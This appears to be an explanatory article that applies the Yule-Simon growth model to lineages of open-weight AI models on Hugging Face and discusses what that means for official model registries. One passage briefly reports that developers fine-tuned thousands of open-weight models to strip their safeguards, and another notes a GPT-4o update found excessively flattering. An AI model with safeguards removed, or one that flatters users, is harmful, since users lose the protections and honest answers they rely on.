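# The Yule process, the concentration of fine-tuned models in a few lineages, and the registration of open-weight models

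## Base models, their derivatives and what a registry records

The Yule process is a mathematical model of growth in which every member of a group gives rise to new members at the same constant rate. The statistician Udny Yule published it in 1925 to explain why a few biological genera contain many species while most contain only one or two. AI models that developers publish for others to modify show a similar imbalance. A few popular originals have thousands of modified versions, and most have hardly any. This imbalance matters to governments that want an official register of AI models, because they have to decide which of these models to include.

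### Open weights and the four kinds of derivative

A neural network computes its outputs from a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the network does its task well. A model is open-weight if anyone who accepts its licence can download, run and change its trained weights. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licences, considers open weights to fall short of open source AI. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, noting that most "open" models come with their weights but without the training code and data.

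A developer cannot take back an open-weight release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, in the same way, because nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. Anyone with a copy can also alter it and share the result, which others can then alter and share.

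A derivative is a model made from another model's weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the Hugging Face ecosystem, uses this definition in its instructions for annotators, which exclude models that reuse only another's architecture or code. Under this definition, training a model on another system's outputs does not make it a derivative of that system either, because the training passes on no weights. Such training can still influence a model strongly, and Chae and colleagues complain that developers rarely disclose it in any standard form.

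The four usual ways of making a derivative do quite different things to the weights. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines all four.

To fine-tune a model, a developer starts from its published weights and continues training it on new data, such as medical questions with good answers. Training adjusts the weights to fit this data, and the result is a complete model that runs without the original.

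An adapter is a small set of new weights that a developer adds to a model and trains while the original weights stay frozen. In the common method called LoRA, the adapter for a weight matrix *W* is the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and the model computes with *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, the adapter holds 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. The published file is therefore small, but it cannot be used without the model it was trained on.

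Quantization stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits, so that the model takes up less memory and runs faster. It involves no new data and usually no training. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model of 7 billion parameters from about 14 gigabytes to about 3.5. The quantized version behaves much like the original, with some loss of accuracy.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models arithmetically, again without further training. In the simplest case, the developer averages each weight with its counterparts in the other models, so the models must share an architecture. A merge is the only one of the four with more than one parent by design.

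Wei and colleagues collected the records of all 2,556,240 models on Hugging Face as of 3 February 2026 and built a network from those with usable parent links. The network contains 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tunes, 124,908 quantized models and 14,455 merges.

### How Hugging Face records parentage

Hugging Face is the largest public platform for sharing models, and nearly everything known about which models derive from which others comes from its records. Each model has its own repository, usually with a model card, a text file that describes the model. The card opens with structured metadata, including a `base_model` field that holds the parent's name. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation explains that the field takes a single name or, for a merge, a list of names. The platform infers whether the relation is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantization or a merge, unless the uploader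 has set it by hand. The parent's name then appears on the derivative's page, and visitors can search for every model whose card lists a given parent.

The uploader supplies this information, though many training libraries fill in the metadata automatically. Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, part of its course for developers, says that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models", and many uploaders leave the information out. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than 30 per cent of the platform's models named a parent. Almost a year later, Wei and colleagues found valid derivation links for 750,495 models, or 29 per cent.

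Estimates of the share of models with no card at all differ. Horwitz and colleagues put it at more than half. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found cards for 67 per cent of models in a snapshot of 1.86 million, which would leave a third without one. Chae and colleagues found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models, so the gaps are mostly among obscure models. They therefore matter less for studying the models people actually use than for counting derivatives, most of which are obscure.

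A record that lists no parent model is ambiguous. The developer may have trained the model from scratch, or may have fine-tuned a well-known model and left the field blank.

Hugging Face stores a creation time for each repository, but according to its *Hub Python Library documentation* the earliest possible value is 2 March 2022, the day it began to keep them. Laufer and colleagues confirmed that every older model carries that date. Some of the most heavily reused models, such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, are older, so their records do not show how long people have been making derivatives of them. Any estimate of how fast a lineage grows has to allow for this.

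### Roots, lineages and the Granite example

If someone makes model B from model A, A is the parent and B is the child. A root is a model with no recorded parent. A lineage is a root and all its direct and indirect derivatives, and lineage size is the number of models in it, including the root. A model with no recorded parent or children is a lineage of size one.

"Root" is more exact here than "base model". People often use "base model" to mean a model trained from scratch, but in the `base_model` field it means the immediate parent, whatever that parent's origin. Wei and colleagues give the example of Qwen2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a fine-tune of it, and an independent developer's quantized version names the Instruct model as its base. The root of all three is Qwen2.5-7B.

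The ambiguity seems to have affected the counts. Wei and colleagues list 61,386 base models alongside the four kinds of derivative, and the five figures add up to 29,289 more than the 685,139 models in the network. They also report 29,286 models that have both a parent and derivatives. The near match suggests that these models were counted twice, once as derivatives and once as bases. If so, subtracting them from the base models leaves about 32,100 roots in the network.

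Two conventions affect how large a lineage looks. Developers often release a model in several sizes at once, and each size is usually its own root, which makes lineages smaller. Laufer and colleagues, for example, treat Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B as founders of separate families, although the same company released them under the same name. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises developers to consider putting quantized versions in separate repositories and linking them through `base_model`. One fine-tune may therefore appear as several models, which makes lineages larger without adding anything that behaves very differently.

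Laufer and colleagues describe one tree in detail, that of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. In their snapshot, the tree had 147 models, including IBM's original and 146 derivatives, many of them made by open-source developers. The original had eighteen children, of which five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantizations. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had children, and one had far more descendants than the other. The tree had five generations.

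The other 128 derivatives, 88 per cent of the total, therefore all descend from those two fine-tunes. Someone who looked only at the models made directly from IBM's release would have seen just eighteen. A single tree cannot establish what is typical, but this one shows that a lineage can grow mainly through its later members, and that models made from the same parent can have very different numbers of descendants.

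### What a registry holds

A model registry here means an official or platform-run database that records each model's origin, properties and responsible developer. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments set up such databases for the most capable models. An entry would give the developer's legal name and contact details, the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, the results of any safety evaluations, and whether the weights are open. The paper compares this with the US Food and Drug Administration's registers of drugs, medical devices and food facilities. The authorities can use such a register to find out that a product exists and whom to call when something goes wrong, though registration does not make the product safe.

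In software engineering, "model registry" typically means a company's private store of model versions. Convergence Analysis' *AI Model Registries* (2024), a review of existing rules that shares its title with the proposal, warns readers not to confuse the two meanings. The registry in MLflow, a widely used tool for managing machine-learning projects, numbers each version and links it to the training run that produced it, a link that MLflow's documentation calls "lineage". Such a store helps a team find and restore its own models, but it doesn't track the models that other people make from them.

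It is hard for an official registry to define what counts as a separate model. McKernon and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, a family that had eight models when it was published and at least fifty by the time they wrote. They propose one entry per family, with full details only for its most capable members. Developers would normally report just the name of a version that is not much more capable than those already registered. Drug regulation offers a precedent, since a single entry can cover tablets with the same active ingredient in several strengths.

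That works when one company makes the whole family and can be asked to list it, but an open-weight lineage has no such company. IBM released the root of the Granite tree, and the people who extended it didn't need IBM's permission or have to tell IBM what they had done. Someone has to decide whether all 147 models need their own entries or only IBM's original does, with the others listed under it.

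The case for listing every derivative is that a root model's entry may misdescribe its descendants. Casper and colleagues report that developers have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and the safety tests in the original's entry would be of little use in judging those versions. But there are a great many derivatives, and many of their entries would add nothing. The thirteen quantizations of Granite, for example, would produce thirteen near-copies of IBM's entry. The filings may also be poor, since people who make derivatives tend to write little even for their own users. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that around 30 per cent of derivatives have cards with wording that marks the text as automatically generated.

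Listing roots and attaching derivatives to them takes much less work, though it depends on parent links that uploaders are free to omit. How many models it would cover depends on how the derivatives are distributed among the roots. The network that Wei and colleagues built has about 21 models for every root. If every lineage had 21 members, registering a hundred roots would cover 0.3 per cent of the models, but if a hundred lineages held most of the models, registering the roots of those lineages would cover most of the network.

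If lineage sizes follow the distribution that the Yule process predicts, a regulator can work out how many registry entries would cover a given share of the models already uploaded. A good fit would not establish that lineages grow as the process assumes, with every model attracting derivatives at the same constant rate, because quite different kinds of growth can produce similar distributions of sizes. If lineages do grow that way, nobody can tell on release day which of two new root models will have the larger lineage. But if some models attract more derivatives for lasting reasons of their own, a regulator might be able to identify them early.

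## The Yule process and the lineage sizes it predicts

### Willis's counts and Yule's assumptions

In the early 1920s the botanist J. C. Willis collected counts of the species in each genus, the rank just above species in biological classification. One of his tables covers the leaf beetles, with 9,997 species in 627 genera. Of these genera, 215 had a single species, 90 had two and 38 had three. Sixteen genera had more than 100 species each, and together they held 38 per cent of the species in the table. Snakes, lizards, legumes and another group of beetles had much the same pattern.

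Willis thought that large genera are large mainly because they are old. Yule (1925), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evolution*, worked out what sizes to expect if age and chance alone determine them. He assumed that every species has the same constant probability per unit of time of producing a new species in its own genus. Any genus may also give rise to a new genus, at one constant rate, however many species it contains. He assumed no extinctions except in rare catastrophes, which he set aside. He called equal and constant rates "unlikely to be in accordance with the facts" but assumed them to keep the mathematics manageable.

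If we read "model" for species and "lineage" for genus, Yule's result becomes a prediction about open-weight models.

### Deriving the size law

Suppose each species produces new species at rate *s*. A genus with *n* species then gains new ones at rate *sn*, so it grows faster as it gets larger.

Take a genus that began with one species a time *a* ago. The chance that the founder has produced nothing since is e^(−sa), and this is the probability that the genus still has one species. For the genus to have exactly two, the founder must produce a second species at some moment *u*, and then neither of them may produce another in the remaining time. The chance of no further births is e^(−2s(a−u)). Adding up over all possible moments *u* gives e^(−sa)(1 − e^(−sa)). The same reasoning for larger sizes gives

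P(n | a) = e^(−sa) × (1 − e^(−sa))^(n−1)

This is a geometric distribution, in which each extra species multiplies the probability by the same factor. The mean size is e^(sa), so it doubles at regular intervals. After one doubling period, half of the genera still have one species, a quarter have two and an eighth have three. After five periods the mean is 32, but one genus in 32 still has only one species and about 4 per cent have more than 100. Yule did not give the variance. *Reading Yule in light of the history and present of macroevolution* (Pennell and MacPherson, 2024) gives it as e^(sa)(e^(sa) − 1), so the standard deviation is almost as large as the mean once a genus has had time to grow.

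Chance alone still can't explain the genus sizes in Willis's table. The average leaf-beetle genus has about 16 species. If all the genera were the same age, only 6 per cent would have a single species, compared with the 34 per cent Willis found, and a genus of 681 species, the largest in his table, would be practically impossible.

Differences in age supply what is missing. If genera multiply at rate *g*, their number grows as e^(gt), and at any moment most of them are young. After a long time, the ages follow an exponential distribution with density g·e^(−ga). Weighting the geometric distribution by these ages gives the overall probability that a genus has *n* species:

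P(n) = ∫₀^∞ g·e^(−ga) × e^(−sa)(1 − e^(−sa))^(n−1) da

Now write x = e^(−sa) and ρ = g/s. The integral becomes

P(n) = ρ ∫₀¹ x^ρ (1 − x)^(n−1) dx = ρ·B(n, ρ+1)

This is the Yule-Simon distribution. B is the beta function, which is simply the standard name for an integral of this kind: B(p, q) = ∫₀¹ x^(p−1)(1 − x)^(q−1) dx. Swapping *p* and *q* does not change its value. For whole numbers it equals (p−1)!(q−1)!/(p+q−1)!. In practice it is easier to start from P(1) = ρ/(1+ρ) and find each later value from the one before:

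P(n) = P(n−1) × (n−1)/(n+ρ)

Baur and Bertoin (2020) note in *On a Two-Parameter Yule-Simon Distribution* that, for large *n*, B(n, ρ+1) is close to Γ(ρ+1)·n^−(1+ρ), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. The probability of size *n* therefore falls as n^−(1+ρ). Yule had a rough argument for this before he had the exact formula. It ignores chance and assumes that a genus of age *a* has exactly e^(sa) species. A genus must then be older than another by ln(10)/s to be ten times as large. The share of genera that reach a given age falls exponentially with that age, by a factor of 10^ρ over that extra time. The share of genera larger than *n* therefore falls as n^−ρ, and the share of exactly size *n* falls as n^−(1+ρ).

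A small ρ means that species multiply quickly compared with genera, and the largest genera then hold more of the total. (Yule's own ρ is s/g, the inverse of the one here.)

### How well the law fitted Willis's data

For the leaf beetles, Yule's estimate corresponds to ρ = 0.52. He chose his parameters to match the share of single-species genera and the mean genus size, so only the rest of the distribution tests the theory. The formula gives 86 genera with two species and 49 with three, while Willis had counted 90 and 38. It gives about 24 genera with more than 100 species, while the actual number was 16. Overall, chance alone would produce a worse fit about three times in four.

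These figures come from a version of the law for a limited time, about six doubling periods from the start. The proportion of small genera approaches its limit early. With the leaf-beetle rates, 57 per cent of genera have one species after one doubling period and 37 per cent after three, compared with 34 per cent in the limit. The proportion of large genera takes much longer to approach its limit. Genera with more than 50 species make up 4 per cent of the total after five periods and 12 per cent in the limit. A young population will therefore have fewer very large groups than the limiting law predicts, even if it grows exactly as Yule assumed.

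Yule argued that the more closely his theory agreed with the data, the more probable it was that his assumptions were correct. One of his own checks weakens that argument, because a single law closely fitted the sizes of genera that had unequal rates. He mixed two equal groups of genera, one with ρ = 0.77 and the other with ρ = 0.5, and fitted the law to the mixture. Out of 10,000 genera, the mixture had 1,453 with two species, and the fitted law gave 1,465. For ten species, the numbers were 125 and 127.

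### Simon's version

The economist and social scientist Herbert Simon reached the same distribution in a different way. Bensman, Smolinsky and Sage (2014), in *Comparison of the Research Effectiveness of Chemistry Nobelists and Fields Medalist Mathematicians*, trace his interest to the philologist George Zipf, who had found striking regularities in word frequencies and city populations. Simon accepted that the regularities were genuine but considered Zipf's explanation of them spurious. In *On a class of skew distribution functions*, Simon (1955) conjectured that such different data look alike because similar random mechanisms produce them.

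Applied to models, Simon's mechanism adds them one at a time and ignores the time between arrivals. With a fixed probability α, the new model is a root and starts a lineage. Otherwise it is a derivative of a model chosen at random from all those that already exist. If *N* models already exist, a lineage with *n* members gains the new one with probability (1−α)*n*/*N*.

This is preferential attachment, in which a group gains members in proportion to the number it already has. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Re-inventing Willis*, recount that Derek Price used Simon's model in 1976 to explain how citations are spread over scientific papers, and that the model got its current name when Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert rediscovered it in 1999. Under preferential attachment, a large lineage can grow faster without a better reputation because it contains more possible parents.

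Simon found the sizes by bookkeeping. Once there are *N* models, there are about αN lineages. Let N₁ be the number of lineages with one member. Each arrival adds one such lineage with probability α, and removes one with probability (1−α)N₁/N, when somebody makes the first derivative of a root that had none. In the long run N₁ grows in proportion to *N*, so

N₁/N = α − (1−α)N₁/N

Solving this and dividing by the αN lineages gives a single-member share of 1/(2−α). The same bookkeeping for larger sizes gives P(n) = P(n−1) × (n−1)/(n + 1/(1−α)), which is Yule's rule with

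ρ = 1/(1−α)

In *Random Graphs Associated to some Discrete and Continuous Time Preferential Attachment*, Pachon, Polito and Sacerdote (2018) give a proof that the actual proportions settle at these values as the number of models grows, and make the connection between the two processes rigorous.

### Tail exponents above and below 2

Since α lies between 0 and 1, Simon's ρ is greater than 1, so his tail exponent, 1 + ρ, is greater than 2. Yule's exponent can take any value above 1.

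In both versions, ρ is the growth rate of the number of lineages divided by the growth rate of a typical lineage. In Simon's version, α is constant, so roots are a fixed share of all models and their number grows as fast as the total. A typical lineage grows at only 1−α times that rate, because some of the new models start lineages of their own. The number of lineages therefore always grows faster than a typical lineage. Yule set *g* and *s* separately, so either can be larger. Simkin and Roychowdhury point out that Willis's counts have an exponent of around 1.5, which only Yule's version can reproduce.

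An exponent below 2 means that derivatives multiply faster than roots. Suppose each lineage doubles in size every six months on average, while the number of roots doubles every year. Then ρ is 0.5 and the exponent is 1.5. Roots make up a shrinking share of new models, and the average lineage size keeps growing, eventually doubling every year. If the process began with one root, the formulas that Simkin and Roychowdhury derive imply that the expected size of its lineage approaches a fixed share, 1 − ρ, of the expected total, which is half in this example.

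When the exponent is above 2, the average lineage size approaches a finite value as models are added. Bertoin (2018), in *Noise reinforcement for Lévy processes*, gives this value as ρ/(ρ−1), which equals 1/α in Simon's model. If one new model in twenty is a root (α = 0.05), the average lineage has twenty members. Simon also solved a version in which α falls as the number of models rises, and this version can produce exponents below 2.

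### A worked example

If α is 0.09, nine of every hundred new models are roots. Then ρ = 1/0.91, or about 1.10, and the tail exponent is about 2.10. The share of lineages with a single member, a root that nobody has built on, is 1/1.91, or 52 per cent. Another 17 per cent have two members and 8 per cent have three. About one lineage in 150 has more than 100 members. The average size is 11.

The power law also gives the share of all models that the largest lineages hold. Let *q* be the fraction of lineages above some size *n*, so that *q* falls as n^−ρ. To find how many models these lineages contain, weight each size by the number of members, which changes the power to n^(1−ρ). Writing this in terms of *q* gives q^((ρ−1)/ρ), and (ρ−1)/ρ is just α. So the top fraction *q* of lineages holds roughly

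q^α

of all models. With α = 0.09, the top 10 per cent of lineages hold 81 per cent of the models, the top 1 per cent hold 66 per cent and the top 0.1 per cent hold 54 per cent. The formula leaves out a constant factor, which is about 1.04 here and would raise the middle figure to 69 per cent. Two thirds is close enough for most purposes. In a population of a million models there would be about 90,000 lineages, and the largest 900 would contain about two thirds of everything.

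The top 1 per cent's share of the models depends heavily on α. It would be about 40 per cent if α were 0.2 and about 79 per cent if α were 0.05.

This large-sample approximation works when the top fraction includes many lineages, but it poorly predicts the sizes of the few largest, which depend on how the process began.

### The advantage of arriving early

Suppose that Simon's process starts with a single root. When there are *j* models in total, the next arrival increases the expected size of the first lineage by a factor of 1 + (1−α)/j. Multiplying these factors together gives an expected size close to N^(1−α)/Γ(2−α) when there are *N* models. The first lineage's expected share of all models is therefore about

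N^(−α)/Γ(2−α)

With α = 0.09, this average share is 56 per cent at a thousand models, 30 per cent at a million and 16 per cent at a billion. *Power Laws for Family Sizes in a Duplication Model* (Durrett and Schweinsberg, 2005) gives the full distribution around the average. Its formulas imply a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points at a million models, so a share of 20 or 40 per cent would not be surprising.

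The first lineage has an expected size of about 300,000 members, while extending the power law to the largest of 90,000 lineages gives only about 34,000. *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) finds that this discrepancy is in general a factor of around 1/α, and reports evidence of the same advantage in citations between scientific papers.

Later roots can expect far less. If the *k*-th model to appear is a root, Durrett and Schweinsberg's results imply that its lineage will have an expected size of about ((N/k)^(1−α)), apart from a small correction for the earliest arrivals. For a million models and α = 0.09, this gives:

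| Position of the root among all models | Expected lineage size |
|---|---:|
| 1st | 300,000 |
| 10th | 36,000 |
| 100th | 4,400 |
| 1,000th | 540 |
| 100,000th | 8 |

A newer lineage can overtake an older one by luck, but it rarely does if the older one has a substantial head start. Counting only the models that join one of the two, the lineages grow like the colours in a Pólya urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the older lineage has *m* members when the newer one begins, the newer one has a (1/2)^m chance of being larger in the long run. That chance is one in eight when *m* is three and one in 1,024 when *m* is ten.

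If two lineages instead start together, every split between them is equally likely in the long run, so there is a one-in-five chance that one ends up at least nine times as large as the other. In this process, age determines which lineages could plausibly be among the largest, luck determines the size differences between lineages of similar age, and model quality has no effect.

Yule made the same point in reverse by asking how old a genus of a given size is likely to be. In his fit to the leaf beetles, a genus with one species had a 0.4 per cent chance of dating from the beginning, compared with 8 per cent for a genus with ten species and 65 per cent for one with a hundred.

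The first lineage's large share depends on starting with one root. If the process began with 100 roots, their lineages would together hold about 44 per cent of a million models, or less than half a per cent each on average. The early lineages would still dominate as a group, but no single one would be likely to. The top-share formula would hardly change, because all 100 would fall well within the top 1 per cent.

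### What the assumptions mean for models

The size law follows from Yule's or Simon's argument only if two lineages with the same number of members have the same chance of gaining the next derivative. A lineage from a famous company must have no lasting advantage over an equally large one from an unknown developer. If it has one, the models differ in fitness.

The rate must also stay constant as models get older, so a model released two years ago has to attract derivatives as quickly as one released last week. Baur and Bertoin analyze the case where each member's rate declines exponentially with its age. When the decline is slow, the sizes still follow a power law, but a steeper one. If the rate of decline is half the initial rate of producing derivatives, the share of lineages above size *n* falls as n^−2ρ instead of n^−ρ. When the decline is faster than the initial rate of production, each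 model has fewer than one derivative on average over its life, and very large lineages almost disappear. A change that affects every model equally, such as the whole platform becoming twice as busy, leaves Simon's sizes the same because they depend only on the order of arrival.

Independence means that one person's decision to make a derivative does not trigger or prevent another's, except by adding a model that others can build on. A developer who uploads a dozen quantized versions in one afternoon breaks this assumption, so the sizes of lineages of the same age no longer follow a geometric distribution exactly. Dependence between lineages matters less. If the growth of two lineages is correlated but each one on its own still grows as a Yule process, the expected distribution is unchanged, though any single snapshot may be further from it.

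Each model must have only one parent, so that it belongs to exactly one lineage. Merging two models from different lineages makes the lineage sizes ambiguous, because the merged model could count towards both. Merges within a single lineage don't have this problem.

Yule's formulas are exact only if nothing ever dies out, so applying them to models requires assuming that no model disappears. Yule believed he could ignore catastrophes because they happen at random, but Pennell and MacPherson explain that later work proved him wrong. On a model-sharing platform, the equivalent of extinction is an uploader deleting a repository.

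The power-law tail also depends on how root models arrive. In Yule's model, existing genera give rise to new ones, whereas a root model, by definition, does not come from another model's weights. Durrett and Schweinsberg note that the mathematics is the same when new families come from outside, as long as they arrive at a rate proportional to the existing population. But if roots arrived at a steady rate while the number of derivatives kept growing, lineage sizes would follow a different distribution, without a power-law tail.

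The Yule process assumes that every model within a lineage attracts derivatives at the same rate, but the size law does not require this. Its derivation uses only the lineage's total rate, *sn*. Suppose a lineage has 100 members and gains 100 derivatives a month. It grows by the same amount whether each member is the parent of one derivative or the root is the parent of them all. Pennell and MacPherson observe that Yule's argument does not require any explicit tree. Equal rates within a lineage affect only the shape of the family tree, meaning how many generations it has and which models have children. Two lineages of 147 models can therefore fit the size law equally well even if one has five generations and the other consists of a root and its direct derivatives.

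## How concentrated derivatives are and how well the predicted sizes fit

A proper test of the size law requires a table like Willis's, showing how many lineages have one member, how many have two, and so on. The main studies of the Hugging Face family tree do not include such a table. They mostly count direct derivatives, the models made directly from a given parent. Those counts show how concentrated derivatives are and allow a rougher comparison with the prediction.

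### Three measurements of concentration

The largest measurement comes from the February 2026 network that Wei and colleagues built. They looked for each model's parent in its tags, then in other metadata fields if the tags did not name one. The network has 685,139 models and 682,785 links between them. Roughly 61,000 models seem to have at least one direct derivative, so about 91 per cent have none.

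Wei and colleagues found that, among models with five or more direct derivatives, the number with exactly *n* derivatives falls roughly as n^−1.92, so the share with more than *n* falls roughly as n^−0.92. Models with over 1,000 direct derivatives are therefore about one-eighth as common as models with over 100. The pattern was similar for each of the main kinds of derivative.

About a year earlier, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, counted the fine-tunes of 4,121 models. Of these models, 52 (1.26 per cent) were the parents of 80 per cent of the fine-tunes. They identified fine-tunes by their tags and names, and acknowledge that they may have missed some because of inconsistent labels. They also left out early models such as GPT-2 and BERT, whose recorded creation dates are too late.

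The 1.26 per cent depends heavily on the denominator. In the same paper, 249 models, or 0.035 per cent of a sample of 714,018, account for 80 per cent of downloads. Downloads are therefore far more concentrated than fine-tunes by percentage, but less concentrated by number of models, since 249 is more than 52. A regulator deciding how many entries to create would care more about the number of models.

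Laufer and colleagues do not give a concentration figure, but their counts of family relationships are enough to calculate one. Their fine-tuning trees, which leave out adapters, quantizations and merges, have 191,072 parent-child links and 119,795,843 pairs of siblings, meaning fine-tunes with the same parent. A parent with *n* fine-tunes contributes n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the most popular parents supply most of them. Each pair involves two fine-tunes, so the average fine-tune has

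2 × 119,795,843 / 191,072 ≈ 1,254

siblings. This is an average over fine-tunes. The average parent has far fewer children, but a typical fine-tune is likely to have a popular parent.

Two fine-tunes picked at random have the same parent about once in 152 tries, as they would if there were only 152 parents, all used equally often. The number 152 is the inverse of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Economists use this inverse to express a market's concentration as an equivalent number of equal-sized firms.

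The same table gives the number of sibling triples as 193,010,561,824, which limits how large the largest family can be. A randomly chosen pair of siblings has an average of 3 × 193,010,561,824 / 119,795,843 ≈ 4,833 further siblings, so at least one parent must have 4,800 or more fine-tunes. No parent can have more than about 10,500, because its children alone would then form more triples than the whole dataset contains. The most popular parent therefore has between 2.5 and 5.5 per cent of the fine-tunes. If we count derivatives of every kind, the model with the most children in this snapshot is FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs.

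Fine-tunes are less concentrated in Laufer and colleagues' data than in Bhandari and colleagues'. If 52 parents have 80 per cent of the fine-tunes, as in Bhandari and colleagues' data, the chance that two random fine-tunes share a parent is lowest when those 52 are equally popular. Even then it is 0.8²/52, or one in 81. In Laufer and colleagues' later dataset it is one in 152. By the same reasoning, the top 52 parents in that dataset can have at most 58 per cent of the fine-tunes, and it takes at least 98 parents to reach 80 per cent. The later dataset is larger and includes the early models, and the two teams identified fine-tunes differently, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. A registry built around the 52 models would probably cover less than 80 per cent of fine-tunes.

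### Counts by developer

Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, lists 151,448 derivatives for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, and 82,506 for Google. Qwen's count is 2.6 times Meta's, which would be about 58,000. Developers added between 180 and 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026.

The third-largest source in the report is Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-fine-tune copies of other developers' models, including many Qwen models. Hugging Face seems to credit derivatives of these Qwen copies to Unsloth. Counting by lineage would move them to Qwen and raise the largest developer's share.

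Other counts for Qwen differ by more than a factor of two. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) gave a narrow figure and a much higher one that included every model with a Qwen tag. Alibaba announced its own total in August (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). The most recent figure comes from Hugging Face's fall report, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

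| Published | Source of the count | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---:|
| March 2026 | Hugging Face | Qwen derivatives | over 113,000 |
| March 2026 | Hugging Face | All models tagged Qwen | over 200,000 |
| August 2026 | Hugging Face | Qwen derivatives | 151,448 |
| August 2026 | Alibaba | Derivatives in Qwen's "ecosystem" | over 300,000 |
| November 2026 | Hugging Face | Qwen derivatives | over 170,000 |

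Hugging Face's narrow figures are consistent with one another, since about 200 new derivatives a day would raise the count from 151,448 to 170,000 in three months. Alibaba's total is about twice Hugging Face's for the same month, and may include models on other platforms or models several generations removed from Qwen.

The share of all derivatives this represents is uncertain. In February, Wei and colleagues' network had 653,042 models with a recorded parent. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻, reports that Hugging Face had 2.96 million public models by the end of July. If documented derivatives grew in proportion to the platform, there were about 756,000 by then. Qwen would have had about 20 per cent of them, and Qwen, Google and Meta together about 39 per cent. These estimates are rough because Hugging Face may define a derivative differently from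 Wei and colleagues.

Many derivatives have hardly any users, so raw counts could exaggerate a developer's importance. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from the newsletter Interconnects, therefore counts only derivatives with more than five downloads. Qwen's share grew throughout 2025 on this measure too. Fine-tunes also became more concentrated among models from five developers (Alibaba, Meta, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek), even though many more organisations were releasing open models.

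### Comparing the measurements with Simon's prediction

Simon's model has only one parameter, α, the share of new models that start a lineage. Wei and colleagues' network appears to contain about 32,100 roots, or 4.7 per cent of its models. That share is too low to use as α, because the network includes only models with a recorded parent or derivative and so omits any root that nobody has built on.

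Simon's formulas provide a correction. In a population of *N* models there are αN lineages, and a share 1/(2−α) of them have a single member. Removing these leaves αN(1−α)/(2−α) roots among N(2−2α)/(2−α) models. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives α/2. The network's 4.7 per cent therefore corresponds to an α of about 0.094. (Dividing the 61,386 "base models" that Wei and colleagues list by the size of the network gives 0.090, but the agreement is a coincidence, because that figure seems to include some derivatives as well as roots.)

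With α at 0.094, the tail exponent for lineage sizes should be 1 + 1/(1−0.094), or 2.10. The measured exponent for direct derivatives is 1.92. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference, because the standard error would be about 0.03 even if only 1,000 models had five or more direct derivatives.

However, the two exponents describe different quantities, lineage size and the number of direct derivatives. Direct derivatives are a fair guide to lineage size if most derivatives come straight from a root. Most fine-tunes in Laufer and colleagues' data do, since only 40,922 of the 191,072 have a parent that is itself a fine-tune. But if every model in a lineage attracted derivatives at the same rate, as Yule assumed, the counts of direct derivatives would not have a power-law tail. A similar exponent for direct derivatives therefore doesn't support the whole Yule process.

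A closer match would not have told us much either. Simon's exponent lies between 2 and 2.11 for any α up to 0.1, so the model predicts nearly the same exponent for every population in which roots are rare. If lineage sizes themselves had an exponent of 1.92, that would rule out Simon's model with a constant α. Yule's version could still produce that exponent if the number of roots grew at 92 per cent of the rate of a typical lineage.

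The share held by the largest lineages is a better test, because it changes a lot with α. Bhandari and colleagues found that the top 1.26 per cent of lineages held 80 per cent of all derivatives. Summing the Yule-Simon distribution for α = 0.094 gives 76 per cent. (The approximation q^α gives 66 per cent for all models, roots included.) If their sample included only models with at least one fine-tune, the fair comparison is with the top 1.26 per cent of lineages that have any derivatives, for which the prediction is 71 per cent.

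That is fairly close for a model with one parameter, but the comparison is loose. α comes from all four kinds of derivative in 2026, while the 80 per cent comes from fine-tunes alone a year earlier. The comparison also uses direct fine-tunes instead of whole lineages. The sample leaves out early roots such as GPT-2 and BERT, which should make it less concentrated than the full population, yet the measured figure is higher than the prediction.

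The prediction is less accurate for the largest lineage. If the process began with a single root, that root's lineage should have about 30 per cent of all models at the network's present size. The most popular parent in Laufer and colleagues' data has at most 5.5 per cent of the fine-tunes. Even if every fine-tune of a fine-tune in the dataset belonged to its lineage, the total would be only 27 per cent, and the true figure must be well below that. This is less of a problem for Simon's model than it looks, because Hugging Face's records begin with many existing models rather than a single root.

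### What counts as a root

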